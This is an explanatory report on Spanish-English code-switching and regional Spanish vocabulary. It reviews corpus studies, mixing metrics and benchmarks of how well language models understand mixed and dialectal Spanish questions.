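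The two theories disagree about the first of these sentences. If "license" is a switch into English, the equivalence constraint predicts that people will avoid *license vencida*, because the adjective would come before the noun in English. But people do say similar phrases, such as *unos desks muy grandes*, and critics have cited many of them as counterexamples.

Poplack replied in 2013 that most of the counterexamples involve single words, which are borrowings and so follow Spanish grammar anyway. She added that bilingual speakers never produced many of the others, and that few of the rest represent a regular pattern in any community. The argument about single words could easily become circular. If *desks* counts as a borrowing because it follows Spanish grammar, then no single word that follows Spanish grammar can count against the constraint.

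To avoid this, researchers need evidence of borrowing that doesn't depend on the disputed phrase. According to *The precedence of community norms*, Torres Cacoullos and Aaron used an earlier set of recordings from New Mexico and southern Colorado to examine when speakers used English-origin nouns without an article or other determiner. They found that the pattern followed Spanish grammar rather than English. This supports Poplack's view for nouns in that region, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true of other kinds of words or other communities.

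Poplack accepts that most language mixing can be explained by models in which words from one language are inserted into the grammatical frame of another, but she thinks these models fail on the rarer switches of several words. The English in a Spanish speaker's question to a chatbot about a license or a benefit will probably be mostly nouns, so Myers-Scotton's insertion model is a convenient description of it, even if Poplack is right about longer switches.

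Carmen Silva-Corvalán recorded four Mexican American adolescents speaking Spanish, their weaker language. They often switched after pauses and false starts, and some of their switches also broke the equivalence constraint. Poplack (1983), in *Bilingual Competence*, objects that the situation was artificial because the adolescents had to speak Spanish to people they knew were bilingual. That objection is reasonable for describing conversation among friends, but a person who grew up with English and uses a chatbot to help fill in a Spanish form for a parent might be in a similar position to the adolescents.

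Both theories describe where speakers can switch, but communities also prefer some of the possible switches over others. Pattichis and colleagues report that when New Mexican bilinguals join two clauses in different languages, they choose Spanish *que* over English "that" 89% of the time, as in *me dijeron que I was gonna run* ("they told me that I was gonna ..."). New Mexicans also say *lo hicieron hire* ("they hired him"), which combines the Spanish verb for "do" with an English verb. According to *Code-Switching Strategies* (Torres Cacoullos, 2020), Puerto Rican Spanish lacks that construction. A test sentence that sounds natural to New Mexican bilinguals may therefore sound strange to Puerto Rican ones.

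### How often people switch

Two collections of recordings provide much of the evidence on how often speakers switch. The Bangor Miami Corpus contains about 265,000 words from 56 informal conversations with 84 speakers, recorded from 2008 to 2011 (Vanhaverbeke, Enghels and colleagues, *Enhancing Code-Switching Research Through Comparable Corpora*, 2025). Vanhaverbeke's team has since recorded speakers in El Paso by the same method so that researchers can compare the two cities. The New Mexico Spanish-English Bilingual corpus, described in a 2018 book by Rena Torres Cacoullos and Catherine Travis, has about 300,000 words from interviews that community members conducted with 40 speakers.

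Estimates of how often bilingual speakers switch languages vary, even for the same corpus. Pattichis and colleagues point out that one research team found switching in 5.8% of the utterances in the Miami corpus and another found it in 9.2%. By either count, more than 90% of the utterances contained no switch.

Pattichis and colleagues analyzed ten interviews from New Mexico. They counted every boundary between two words as a possible switch point and left out single inserted words, which they regard as borrowings. The interviews had between one and six switches per 100 boundaries, and five of the ten had two. These speakers mix languages as a normal part of conversation with one another. Their families have lived alongside English speakers for generations, so recent immigrants may well behave differently.

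Counting single words as switches would change the balance between the two directions as well as the total. Switches of several words went in both directions almost equally, with 53% going from Spanish into English. When the researchers added single words, that share rose to 60%, because New Mexicans insert English words into Spanish more often than Spanish words into English. A study that counts both kinds of switch together would make it seem that people are drifting into English, when many of them are speaking Spanish with English nouns in it.

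Pattichis and colleagues recommend counting intonation units, which are stretches of speech with a single melody, instead of word boundaries, because a switch is much less likely at some word boundaries than at others. In the wider New Mexico data, 88% of 9,375 switches came at the edge of an intonation unit. The other 12% came inside one, as in *Y para nosotros it was a snap* ("and for us it was a snap"). Counting intonation units gives switch rates 2.5 to 4 times as high and separates the speakers more clearly. This works for recordings, but typed questions have no intonation units, so researchers who study chatbots still have to count words.

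Beatty-Martínez and colleagues (2020), in *Codeswitching*, found that the great majority of noun phrases in their recordings were entirely in one language. When speakers combined an article and a noun from different languages, they nearly always used a masculine Spanish article with an English noun. The three exceptions included "la guitar". New Mexicans sometimes use the feminine, as in *con la flashlight en una mano* ("with the flashlight in one hand"), so a test writer can't simply make every English noun masculine.

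### Two measures of mixing

Researchers who test language models need to measure how mixed a text is. In *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026) use two measures for CodeMixQA, their benchmark of mixed-language questions. In these measures, *N* is the number of words, the main language is the one with the most words, and a switch point is a boundary between two words in different languages.

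- **Code-mixing index:** (*N* − words in the main language + switch points) / *N*
- **Switch-point fraction:** switch points / (*N* − 1)

For example, the question *¿Dónde puedo renovar mi driver's license si mi green card expired?* ("Where can I renew my driver's license if my green card expired?") has 11 words, six of them Spanish. The language changes three times, before "driver's", after "license" and before "green". The code-mixing index is (11 − 6 + 3) / 11 = 0.73, and the switch-point fraction is 3 / 10 = 0.30. A question entirely in one language would score zero on both.

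Those results depend on treating every English word as a switch. If "driver's license" and "green card" are borrowings, ten of the words count as Spanish and the only switch comes before "expired". The index then falls to (11 − 10 + 1) / 11 = 0.18 and the fraction to 0.10. So how the argument over *desks* and *magazine* is settled can determine whether the same question counts as heavily or lightly mixed.

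Neither measure accounts for grammar, so a high score doesn't mean that a text resembles real bilingual speech. The sentence about John and the car, which all 26 people rejected, also has 11 words. Its six English words and eight switch points give it high scores on both measures, with an index of 1.18 (the index can go above 1) and a fraction of 0.80.

The Spanish–English questions in CodeMixQA, which language models wrote using four methods, have average switch-point fractions of 0.26 to 0.42. Essentially the same formula gave the much lower New Mexico figures of 0.01 to 0.06. But the New Mexico figures cover whole conversations, including long stretches in one language, while CodeMixQA covers only questions that were meant to be mixed, so the gap does not by itself show that the benchmark contains too much switching.

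Suppose a person writes ten sentences of 11 words each. Nine are entirely in Spanish, and one in the middle is the mixed question about the license. That question contains three switches, and the return to Spanish in the next sentence adds a fourth. Four switches over 109 word boundaries give a rate of about 0.04, well within the New Mexico range, even though the question alone has a rate of 0.30. The benchmark's questions could therefore be realistic examples of mixed sentences but would be a poor guide to how often such sentences occur.

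### Do people write to chatbots this way?

Bilingual speakers switch languages more with some listeners than with others. The clearest figures come from Poplack's earlier study of a single Puerto Rican bilingual, described in her 1983 article. When talking informally with other members of the community, the speaker switched 152 times in 30 minutes, or about five times a minute. In informal talk with outsiders, the speaker switched 107 times in two hours, or about once a minute, roughly the same rate as in formal speech.

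The kind of switching also changed with the listener. Single nouns made up 24% of the switches with community members and 65% of those with outsiders. Nearly all the nouns used with outsiders named things that are hard to translate, such as Puerto Rican dishes.

A chatbot doesn't clearly belong to either group. It can read both languages, as a bilingual friend can, but it has no ties to the user's community, and some people may write to it as they would to an office clerk. If most users treat it as an outsider, messages that mix languages will probably be fairly uncommon, and many will probably be in Spanish with one or two English nouns. The names of American documents and offices are likely examples. If users treat it as a friend, they will probably mix languages more, sometimes switching mid-sentence. Both predictions extrapolate from one person's conversations with other people in the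 1970s.

How much speakers switch also depends on the topic and the occasion. Pattichis and colleagues mention a speaker who used seven single English nouns per 10,000 words in one recording and 51 in another. A person might write to a chatbot about a family recipe entirely in Spanish and a minute later use many English terms in a question about health insurance.

People may switch languages differently in writing than in speech, because they can revise a message before sending it, and a phone that corrects spelling in only one language may discourage them from using two. Vanhaverbeke and colleagues describe a long debate in which some scholars find literary switching quite different from conversation, while others find similar structures in both. Pattichis and colleagues point to a difference in frequency, since switching is often far more common in literary texts than in conversation.

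Records of real chatbot conversations would be much better evidence than any of this. The recordings from New York, Miami and New Mexico contain no messages to machines, and OpenAI's usage figures list only one main language per user. Neither source shows how often Spanish speakers in the United States mix languages when they write to a chatbot, or whether immigrants with little English do so less than fluent bilinguals. Mixed-language datasets are also scarce more generally. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), a review of 327 studies of language models and code-switching, still lists this shortage among the main obstacles.

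A study of such records would have to separate established borrowings from other English words. It should also analyze the first message in each conversation separately, because someone who begins in a mixture of Spanish and English and receives a reply in formal Spanish may stop mixing. Her later messages would then reflect the chatbot's style more than her own.

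## Do models handle regional Spanish as well as standard Spanish?

*Guagua*, the Caribbean word for a bus, means a baby in Ecuador and Chile. An Ecuadorian mother who asks a chatbot *¿Puedo llevar a mi guagua a la cita?* wants to know whether she can bring her baby to the appointment. Three abilities are involved in answering her well:

- **Knowing who uses a word**, here that Ecuadorians call a baby a *guagua*.
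- **Understanding the word in a question.** Context often helps with this. Spanish puts *a* before a person, so *a mi guagua* is unlikely to mean a bus.
- **Replying in a suitable variety**, for instance with *guagua* or the more general *bebé*.

A model could understand an Ecuadorian user from context without knowing Ecuadorian vocabulary, and it could also misread her even if it knows the words. A correct answer depends most on understanding the user, but researchers have mostly tested whether models know who uses which word, probably because that is easier to score.

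### Standard Spanish against English

Any loss from regional wording adds to any existing gap between standard Spanish and English. *Leaderboard ODESIA*, from UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, compares models on similar tasks in the two languages and reports that the models are on average 20% less effective in Spanish, with a standard error of four points.

This gap is based on scores adjusted for difficulty, so it does not mean that models get a fifth fewer answers right. On the ten core tasks, the best raw scores average 0.61 in Spanish and 0.60 in English. Because the Spanish and English texts differ in difficulty, UNED estimates that difficulty with simple algorithms that use no linguistic knowledge, then adjusts the best scores accordingly. This is reasonable in principle, but it can turn a tiny difference into a huge one. In a task about detecting mentions of disabilities,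 scores of 0.79 and 0.80 become a gap of 71%. UNED warns that the average gap is only partly representative, because the gap exceeds 200% on the hardest task.

The 20% also comes from models that few members of the public would use. Most are older models from the BERT and RoBERTa families, which classify or label text and don't hold conversations. The other three are small open models with seven or eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

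*Diseño y cálculo de la métrica agregada para medir la brecha español/ingles*, a report by Amigó, Carrillo-de-Albornoz and colleagues on the year to March 2024, describes two experiments the project ran on chatbot models. On three of the leaderboard's tasks, GPT-4 had an average gap of 18% in favour of English. On university entrance exams in eleven subjects, three open models had a gap of 12% in favour of English, while GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Opus did about 1% better in Spanish. However, the team had translated the exams from Spanish, and Amigó and colleagues think the commercial models' training data probably included the original questions and answers.

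Newer models score almost as well in Spanish as in English on exam questions. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice exam available in 42 languages, as a percentage of each model's English score. In Spanish, Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.8%, Opus 5.5 99.3%, Sonnet 5.5 99.0% and Haiku 5.5, the smallest, 98.1%. An earlier version of the page listed Opus 4.1 at 98.1% and Sonnet 4.5 at 98.2%. Differences of a few tenths of a percentage point mean little, since Anthropic excludes up to 1.7% of the questions from each score because safety filters blocked them or the model didn't answer.

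These are the developer's own figures, and the models ran at their highest effort setting, which ordinary chats may not use. They are still much better evidence about current chatbots than the 20% figure. But the page has only one row for Spanish, so it doesn't show whether a model handles Honduran Spanish as well as the edited Spanish of a translated exam.

### Which words belong to which country?

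*Digital Linguistic Bias in Spanish* (Kawasaki, 2026) reports the larger of two tests on this question. Kawasaki gave ten models questions about 934 concepts in 21 countries. The answer key is VARILEX, a database in which local linguists marked which words for each concept predominate in their country. Half the concepts have eight or more possible words, and one has 114.

Kawasaki used two question formats. In the yes/no format, Kawasaki wrote in Spanish, "You are from Honduras, aren't you?" and then asked whether "you" usually use a particular word for the concept. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists all the words for the concept, and the model can select any number that it "usually" uses.

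Scoring the multiple-choice format is awkward, because a model can be partly right and can also be right by luck. Kawasaki uses the Jaccard coefficient, the number of words that appear in both the model's selection and the key divided by the number that appear in either, and then corrects it for chance. The concept "car" has six options: *auto*, *automóvil*, *carro*, *coche*, *concho* and *máquina*. In Mexico, the first four are correct. Suppose a model picks only *carro* and *coche*:

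- **Raw overlap:** two words are in both sets and four are in at least one, so the overlap is 2/4 = 0.50.
- **Chance value:** with *N* options, *s* correct words and *t* selected words, the approximate overlap from random picking is *st* / (*N*(*s* + *t*) − *st*). Here that is 8 / (36 − 8) = 0.286.
- **Adjusted score:** (0.50 − 0.286) / (1 − 0.286) = 0.30.

A perfect selection scores 1 and a random one about 0. Mexicans use both words the model chose in this example, *carro* and *coche*, but it scores only 0.30 because it left out two other words. A score of 0.39 for Mexico therefore doesn't mean that a model recognizes 39% of Mexican vocabulary, and we can infer very little from it about how many Mexican words the model would misunderstand.

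The table gives adjusted scores for three of the ten models. Many Spanish speakers in the United States come from the places shown, except Spain and Chile.

| Country | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Mexico | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Guatemala | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| Venezuela | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Puerto Rico | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
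| Dominican Republic | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Cuba | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| El Salvador | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Colombia | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| Chile | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Nine of the ten models score highest on Spain. The tenth, Llama 3.1 8B, does slightly better on Equatorial Guinea, a former Spanish colony in Africa. All ten score lowest on Chile.

The low scores for Chile may reflect errors in the answer key. For "car", the key accepts only *carro* and *coche* there, although the everyday Chilean word is *auto*. Kawasaki reports that one model chose *máquina*, *auto* and *automóvil*, and all three were marked wrong. Kawasaki suggests that traditional descriptions of Chilean vocabulary may not match what appears on the web. If the key is outdated or wrong for many Chilean entries, models lose points for correct answers, which would explain why ten models from six developers all do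 worst on Chile.

In the yes/no format, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a recall of 0.015, meaning that it answered yes for only 1.5% of the words that people in a given country use. In 15 of the 21 countries, it never correctly answered yes.

Ignorance of regional Spanish is a poor explanation for Haiku's result, because the model averaged 0.259 in the multiple-choice format, well above the 0.110 that always picking the first three options scored in an earlier version of the study. Haiku may instead tend to avoid answering "yes". The yes/no prompt asks it to confirm that it comes from Honduras and to describe how it speaks, and "no" is arguably the truthful answer for a computer program. The multiple-choice prompt assumes the same fictional identity but doesn't include "no" as an option.

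Gemma 4 12B and Mistral Small 24B also did very badly in the yes/no format and much better in the other format. Reluctance to role-play can't fully explain Haiku's results, since it said yes more readily when the country was Spain. Asking "Do people in Honduras use this word?" would test a model's knowledge of Honduran usage without requiring it to answer as a Honduran.

None of the ten models is among the strongest of late 2026. The first version of the study tested GPT-4o and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The successors scored only a little higher in the multiple-choice format (0.34 each, against 0.31 for GPT-4o) and slightly lower in the yes/no format. This suggests that better exam results don't necessarily bring better knowledge of regional words, though the comparison covers only one company's models.

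### Thirty questions on seven varieties

In *Es igual pero no es lo mismo*, Mayor-Rocher, Pozo and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller test, but one that covered grammar as well as vocabulary. They wrote 20 grammar questions and 10 vocabulary questions, and gave all 30 to nine models for each of seven varieties of Spanish. The prompt told the model where it was from and asked it to choose the most natural option. A "Mexican or Central American" model, for example, should prefer *vístete y córrele* (get dressed and hurry) to *vístete y corre*.

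| Variety | GPT-4o, correct out of 30 | Average of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | 29 | 22.7 |
| Río de la Plata (Argentina and its neighbors) | 28 | 15.9 |
| Chile | 24 | 16.6 |
| Continental Caribbean | 22 | 15.4 |
| Mexico and Central America | 21 | 14.8 |
| Andes | 21 | 13.7 |
| Antilles (the Caribbean islands) | 21 | 13.6 |

The table shows the number of correct answers because the published scores, which subtract points for errors, contain at least one mistake. A small Llama model is listed with a score of 12.35 for the Antilles, although it answered only 10 questions correctly. With 30 questions, the difference between 21 and 22 correct answers is not meaningful. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues acknowledge that the test is short and that some questions may not represent a variety well. One of their sample questions lists Chilean Spanish under both of its answers.

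Spain's lead is too large for such problems to explain, and it agrees with Kawasaki's result. The two studies' results differ on Chile. In this study, GPT-4o did better on Chilean Spanish than on four of the other varieties and scored nine out of ten on its vocabulary, which adds to the doubts about Kawasaki's answer key.

Models did surprisingly badly on Mexican and Central American Spanish, given that it is the variety with the most speakers. It is also the most important one for immigrants in the United States, but the test treats it as a single variety. The prompt describes someone born in "Mexico, Guatemala, Costa Rica, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama or El Salvador", so the results don't show whether models handle a Mexican who says *tú* differently from a Salvadoran who says *vos*.

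This test measures whether a model can identify the natural form for a region, not whether it understands that form. Most models failed to choose *¿Cómo tú te llamas?* (What's your name?) as the natural form for the Caribbean islands, but all of them would almost certainly understand the question if a Dominican user typed it.

### Does more text explain the lead for Spain?

*El Sesgo Lingüístico Digital (SLD) en la inteligencia artificial* (Muñoz-Basols, Palomares Marín and Moreno Fernández, 2024) introduced the term "digital linguistic bias" for two effects of how developers build language models. The models learn mainly from English, so their Spanish may take on features of English. They may also favor some varieties of Spanish, because those varieties supply far more text than others.

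Spain accounts for about half of the text in CEREAL, a collection of Spanish web pages sorted by country, but only around a tenth of the world's native Spanish speakers. In the counts Kawasaki takes from CEREAL, Spain has 48.8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), Mexico has 10.8 billion, and Puerto Rico has 74 million. The makers of commercial models don't publish their training data, so researchers use such counts as a stand-in.

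It is harder to establish whether the amount of text explains the scores. Mayor-Rocher and colleagues found a nearly perfect correlation (0.94) between a variety's average score and its number of words in CEREAL. However, they had only seven varieties, and Spain is so far above the others in both text and score that it could produce most of the correlation by itself.

In the first version of his study, which covered 21 countries, Kawasaki found no significant correlation and concluded that the quantity of text did not explain the differences. In the current version, which covers ten models, he reaches a different conclusion, but the result is sensitive to which countries are included. For Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, the rank correlation between a country's multiple-choice score and its amount of text is about 0.48, and it rises to 0.80 without Chile and Equatorial Guinea. For GPT-4o, leaving out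 the same two countries raises the correlation from 0.29 to 0.55.

There are independent reasons to set Chile and Equatorial Guinea aside, although dropping inconvenient cases after seeing the results is usually bad practice. Chile's answer key is doubtful. Equatorial Guinea has the least text, but as Kawasaki points out, its vocabulary is close to Spain's, so models can do well on it using what they learned from Spain's text. The amount of text probably matters, and so does how much a country's vocabulary overlaps with that of a country with plenty of text.

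### The missing mainland

Neither Kawasaki nor Mayor-Rocher and colleagues cover the Spanish of the mainland United States. The nearest substitute is Puerto Rico, one of Kawasaki's 21 "countries", which is directly relevant to Puerto Ricans who have moved to New York or Florida. GPT-4o does about as well on Puerto Rico as on most of Latin America, while Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite scores lower there than anywhere except Chile.

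Puerto Rico's score is a poor guide to how well a model handles Spanish in Los Angeles. Mexico's would be better, because most Hispanic residents of Los Angeles have roots in Mexico. But no country's score shows whether a model can correctly interpret *aplicación* when someone in Houston uses it to mean an application form, or *lánlor* when a New York tenant uses it to mean a landlord. People from Mexico and El Salvador use such words after they move to the US, and a test that sorts Spanish by country of origin doesn't cover them. The omission is understandable, since researchers built these datasets to study dialects, not to test safety.

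### Understanding regional text

To test understanding, researchers need questions whose correct answer depends on meaning and stays the same when the wording changes. *Lost in Variation?* (Bengoetxea, Gonzalez-Dios and Agerri, 2025) uses natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, *Hoy perdí la guagua* (I missed the bus today) contradicts *Hoy tomé el autobús a tiempo* (I caught the bus on time today), but a reader can see this only by knowing that *guagua* is a Caribbean word for "bus".

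They started with 621 sentence pairs in standard Spanish, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had translated from Basque and people had checked. Six speakers from Cuba, Ecuador, Uruguay and two regions of Spain (Andalusia and Tenerife) then rewrote sentences in their own varieties. These are the results for the larger models, using the prompt that gave each its best score in standard Spanish:

| Model | Standard Spanish | Regional Spanish | Change in points |
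|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 77.3% | 75.5% | −1.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 77.0% | 74.6% | −2.4 |

The size of the drop depends on the prompt. With a prompt that gave no worked examples, Llama's score fell by almost eight points, from 62.2% to 54.3%. Most of the other drops were under two points. Regional Basque was much harder for both models, and Llama lost more than 11 points on it with the same prompt as in the table.

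Even the small drop in Spanish may partly reflect which sentences the speakers happened to rewrite more than once. When Bengoetxea and colleagues removed the repeats, Llama scored 77.1% on regional Spanish and 77.3% on standard Spanish, a difference of one answer in 621. A difference that small can't be statistically significant, although they report it as highly significant. Their chi-square test of independence may instead have detected that a model tends to get the same pairs right in both versions.

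Spelling seems to matter more than vocabulary. Bengoetxea and colleagues broke down the results by region for an older model, XLM-RoBERTa. The model did best on the sentences from Ecuador and Uruguay, where the writers changed words and verb forms (such as *pude* for *he podido*, "I was able to") but kept standard spelling. It did worse on those from Cuba, Andalusia and Tenerife, where the writers often spelled words as they sound, as in *mihma* for *misma* (same) and *fuersa* for *fuerza* (strength).

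Few people would type *mihma* to a chatbot, but *fuersa* is an ordinary spelling mistake because most Latin Americans pronounce *s* and *z* alike. People who grew up in the United States without schooling in Spanish are especially likely to make it. A test of US Spanish should include such spellings, because word lists don't capture them.

The study may also understate the problem. Some of the writers had trouble adding any regional features, and one of the changes, *nuevos edificios* (new buildings) for *construcción futura* (future construction), is hardly regional. All six writers had a background in linguistics or language technology. None wrote Mexican or Central American Spanish, and only the Cuban writer's country has sent large numbers of immigrants to Florida.

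### A comparison with African American English

English has a more demanding test of the same kind. Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 mathematics, logic, programming and planning problems in that dialect. Other speakers checked that the rewrites sounded natural, and further checks made sure the rewrites kept all the information needed for the answer.

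When the models were given the problems without added instructions, their average accuracy fell from 59.7% in standard English to 52.9% in African American English. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 83.2% to 71.6%. About four-fifths of that drop came from planning problems, which require working out how long a set of steps takes when some can happen at the same time. Its accuracy on those fell from 78% to 31%, but telling it to think step by step raised its planning score in African American English to 66%. GPT-o1, which OpenAI trained to reason before answering, lost only 2.6 points overall.

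So the loss can be large, concentrated in one kind of task, and much smaller when a model reasons first. The planning result is a reason for concern about questions on public services, which often involve several steps and deadlines. An inference test with two short sentences would not detect a similar weakness in Spanish.

Lin and colleagues also tried to find out what caused the errors. They added typing mistakes to the standard English versions until the text was as hard for the models to predict as African American English, and the larger models still did better on the misspelled text than on the dialect. They then used grammatical rules to insert features of African American English automatically, which lowered scores, but less than the human rewriting did. Part of the difficulty came from ordinary phrases that no rule covered, such as "wrap it up" where the original asked the model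 to encode an answer.

The same may well be true of Spanish. If so, a test that merely replaces *autobús* with *guagua* would underestimate the effect of a real Dominican question. But the size of the drop in English can't be applied to Spanish, because the differences between the varieties aren't the same in the two languages, and the models tested date from 2024. Telling the models to rephrase the problem in standard English before answering did not remove the gap, so users can't count on "put this in standard Spanish first" to close it.

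### What would a suitable reply look like?

None of the three Spanish studies measured whether models can write in a regional variety, which Kawasaki notes as an open question. A model that picks *carro* from a list for Mexico might still write *coche* when answering Mexican users. Muñoz-Basols and colleagues suggest that users who are aware of the bias can correct for it, for example by asking for Mexican Spanish, but this only helps people who know they can ask. Anthropic advises developers to state the reply language explicitly and mentions the need for regional awareness, but the examples in its guidance specify only a language, without a regional variety.

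A reply may not need to match the user's variety of Spanish closely. Most people can read standard Spanish, and a chatbot that imitates Caribbean speech may strike a Dominican as mocking. But a reply does have to avoid words that the reader will take in another sense. For example, a model shouldn't tell an Ecuadorian to take the *guagua* to the immigration office, because the word means "bus" in the Caribbean but "baby" in Ecuador.

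Wording that looks like bias from English in a model's Spanish may be normal in US Spanish. For example, *Puede aplicar en línea* (you can apply online) shows the influence of English, but it would sound natural to a Spanish speaker who has lived in Chicago for twenty years. Someone who arrived from Colombia last month may find it odd, and if the chatbot then tells her to download *la aplicación*, she may look for an app when she needs a form.

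## Do models answer worse when Spanish and English are mixed?

Sheth and colleagues conclude from their review that most language models still handle mixed input poorly. Models usually answer a mixed question somewhat less accurately than the same question in English. It is much less clear whether they also answer it less accurately than the same question in Spanish, which is the comparison that matters for someone who couldn't write the whole question in English.

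### Compared with English

CodeMixQA, the benchmark by Winata and colleagues, starts from 1,000 English questions about obscure facts, such as the year in which a great fire damaged the Süleymaniye Mosque. GPT-5.2 rewrote every question in four ways for each pair of languages. The example rewrites here are invented to show how the methods differ.

| Method | Instruction to GPT-5.2 | Invented example |
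|---|---|---|
| Random | Replace words or phrases at random, up to half of the text | Where can I renovar my driver's license si my green card expired? |
| Selective | Mix the languages in a natural way | ¿Dónde puedo renovar mi driver's license if my green card expired? |
| English grammar | Mix naturally but keep the English sentence structure | Where can I renew mi licencia if mi tarjeta de residente expired? |
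| Spanish grammar | Mix naturally but keep the Spanish sentence structure | ¿Dónde puedo renovar mi driver's license si mi green card ya venció? |

Eleven models then answered from what they had learned in training. Over all the language pairs, their scores fell by about 11% on average. This is a relative drop, so a model that scored 20 out of 100 in English would score just under 18 on the mixed versions. For Spanish–English, the eleven relative losses average about 9%. These are the six models with the highest English scores:

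| Model | English | Spanish–English | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 40.1 | 37.9 | −5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 28.3 | 23.5 | −17% |
| Qwen3 30B | 23.7 | 21.1 | −11% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 22.3 | 20.7 | −7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.5 | 17.6 | −10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 13.0 | 11.6 | −11% |

The other five models scored below 9 even in English, so low that changes in their scores mean little. GPT-4.1 had the highest score and lost the smallest share of it, but the second-best model lost the largest share, so a stronger model isn't necessarily more robust. All of these models are well behind the best models of late 2026.

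The drop may be smaller or larger for questions about public services. CodeMixQA tests whether a model can recall a fact that appears in few places. The rules for renewing a license appear on many web pages, but a good answer has to combine several of them and account for the user's state.

CodeMixQA also has no Spanish-only version, so the 11% loss is relative to English and doesn't show whether Spanish speakers would get better answers by avoiding English words.

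### Compared with the other language

Mohamed and colleagues compared how well models answer questions in mixed text and in each of its two languages alone. They didn't include Spanish, and French is the closest substitute among the languages they tested. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to replace nouns in the English versions of three standard tests with French ones, and nouns in the French versions with English ones. The tests cover reading comprehension, general knowledge and whether one sentence follows from another. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the eight models.

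| Model | English | English with French nouns | French | French with English nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 67 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 69 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 61 | 56 | 56 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 52 | 50 | 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 57 | 52 | 52 | 55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54 | 47 | 43 | 45 |

Every model scored lower on English text when it contained French nouns. English nouns in French text raised the scores of six of the eight models by one to three points and left the two largest unchanged. The gains were much bigger when a model was weak in the main language. Mistral 7B's score, for instance, rose from 35% to 48% when Arabic text contained English nouns.

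The last column is closest to what an immigrant with little English would probably write, a Spanish sentence with a few English nouns. Judging by the French results, a large model should handle that about as well as plain Spanish. This inference is reasonable because Spanish and French both share much of their vocabulary with English and are common in training data, but it is not direct evidence about Spanish. Mohamed and colleagues presented the work at a conference in July 2026, and the models they tested date from 2024.

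The gains may occur because the test questions were originally in English. Putting English nouns back into the translation restores the original terms, including any the translator rendered badly. If that is the reason, English nouns may also help in questions about US procedures, whose original names are in English.

In *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026) added a baseline that CodeMixQA lacks, the same questions written entirely in the non-English language. They had a model translate the English originals for nine language pairs, including Spanish–English. Their score measures how many words a model's answer shares with the correct one, so their figures aren't comparable with those of Winata and colleagues.

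| Model | English only | Mixed | Other language only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten open models (average) | 14.8 | 11.3 with English grammar, 8.7 with the other grammar | 6.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4 | 20.8 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.0 | 16.9 | 11.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.6 | 17.7 | 16.1 |

On average, models scored lower on mixed questions than on English ones, and higher than on questions entirely in the other language. But three of the ten open models, all from the Qwen family, scored lower on mixed questions that used the other language's grammar than on questions entirely in that language.

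The last column probably understates how well the models handle the other languages. Park and colleagues told the models to answer in English and compared the answers with English references, so a model that answered a Korean question correctly in Korean would usually get no credit. The nine languages also include Toba Batak, an Indonesian language with little training text.

A side experiment in the same paper supports this suspicion. Park and colleagues tested four of the models on questions entirely in Spanish, with Spanish instructions and reference answers. The models averaged 12.9, compared with about 12 on English questions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions weren't identical and a model had translated the reference answers, but it suggests that these models answer about as well when everything is in Spanish. If so, they could do worse on mixed Spanish–English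 questions than on questions in either language alone.

Their breakdown by language doesn't show whether mixing Spanish and English makes answers worse, because it has no score for Spanish alone. Scores on Spanish–English questions were 15.8 with English grammar and 12.2 with Spanish grammar. A direct test would need the same questions in English, standard Spanish and a mixture of the two, with credit for correct answers in either language.

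### From the question to the model's reasoning

When a question mixes Spanish and English, a chatbot could mishandle it at several stages, and researchers have measured some of these much better than others.

A model first splits text into tokens. It tends to break rare words into more pieces, and a word in an unexpected language or spelling might become fragments that carry little meaning. The best evidence on this comes from search models, which match queries with documents. In *Code-Switching Information Retrieval*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) added whole Chinese or Japanese words to the vocabularies of two models built for English. They derived a starting meaning for each new word from its English translations.

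For one of these models, e5-large-v2, this raised the average score on mixed Chinese–English queries from 35.3 to 43.5, compared with 47.2 on the English originals. In Japanese it recovered less than half of the loss. The new words came with meanings attached, so better word knowledge may explain the improvement as much as cleaner splitting does. None of these studies ran the experiment in Spanish. Current chatbots were trained on a lot of Spanish, so splitting is probably a minor problem for ordinary words, though it might matter for a spelling such as *lánlor*.

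The model then turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list layer by layer. Park and colleagues averaged these lists over the whole question and measured how similar the result was to the English version and to the version in the other language. They call the difference "anchor bias":

**anchor bias** = similarity to the English version − similarity to the other-language version

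A positive value means the model's internal representation of the mixed question is closer to that of the English question. Across ten models, the average was +0.25 for questions with English grammar and −0.32 for questions with the other language's grammar. The Spanish–English questions followed the same pattern. The versions with English grammar also contain more English words, which explains part of the difference, but a difference remained when Park and colleagues compared only questions with a balanced mix of the two languages.

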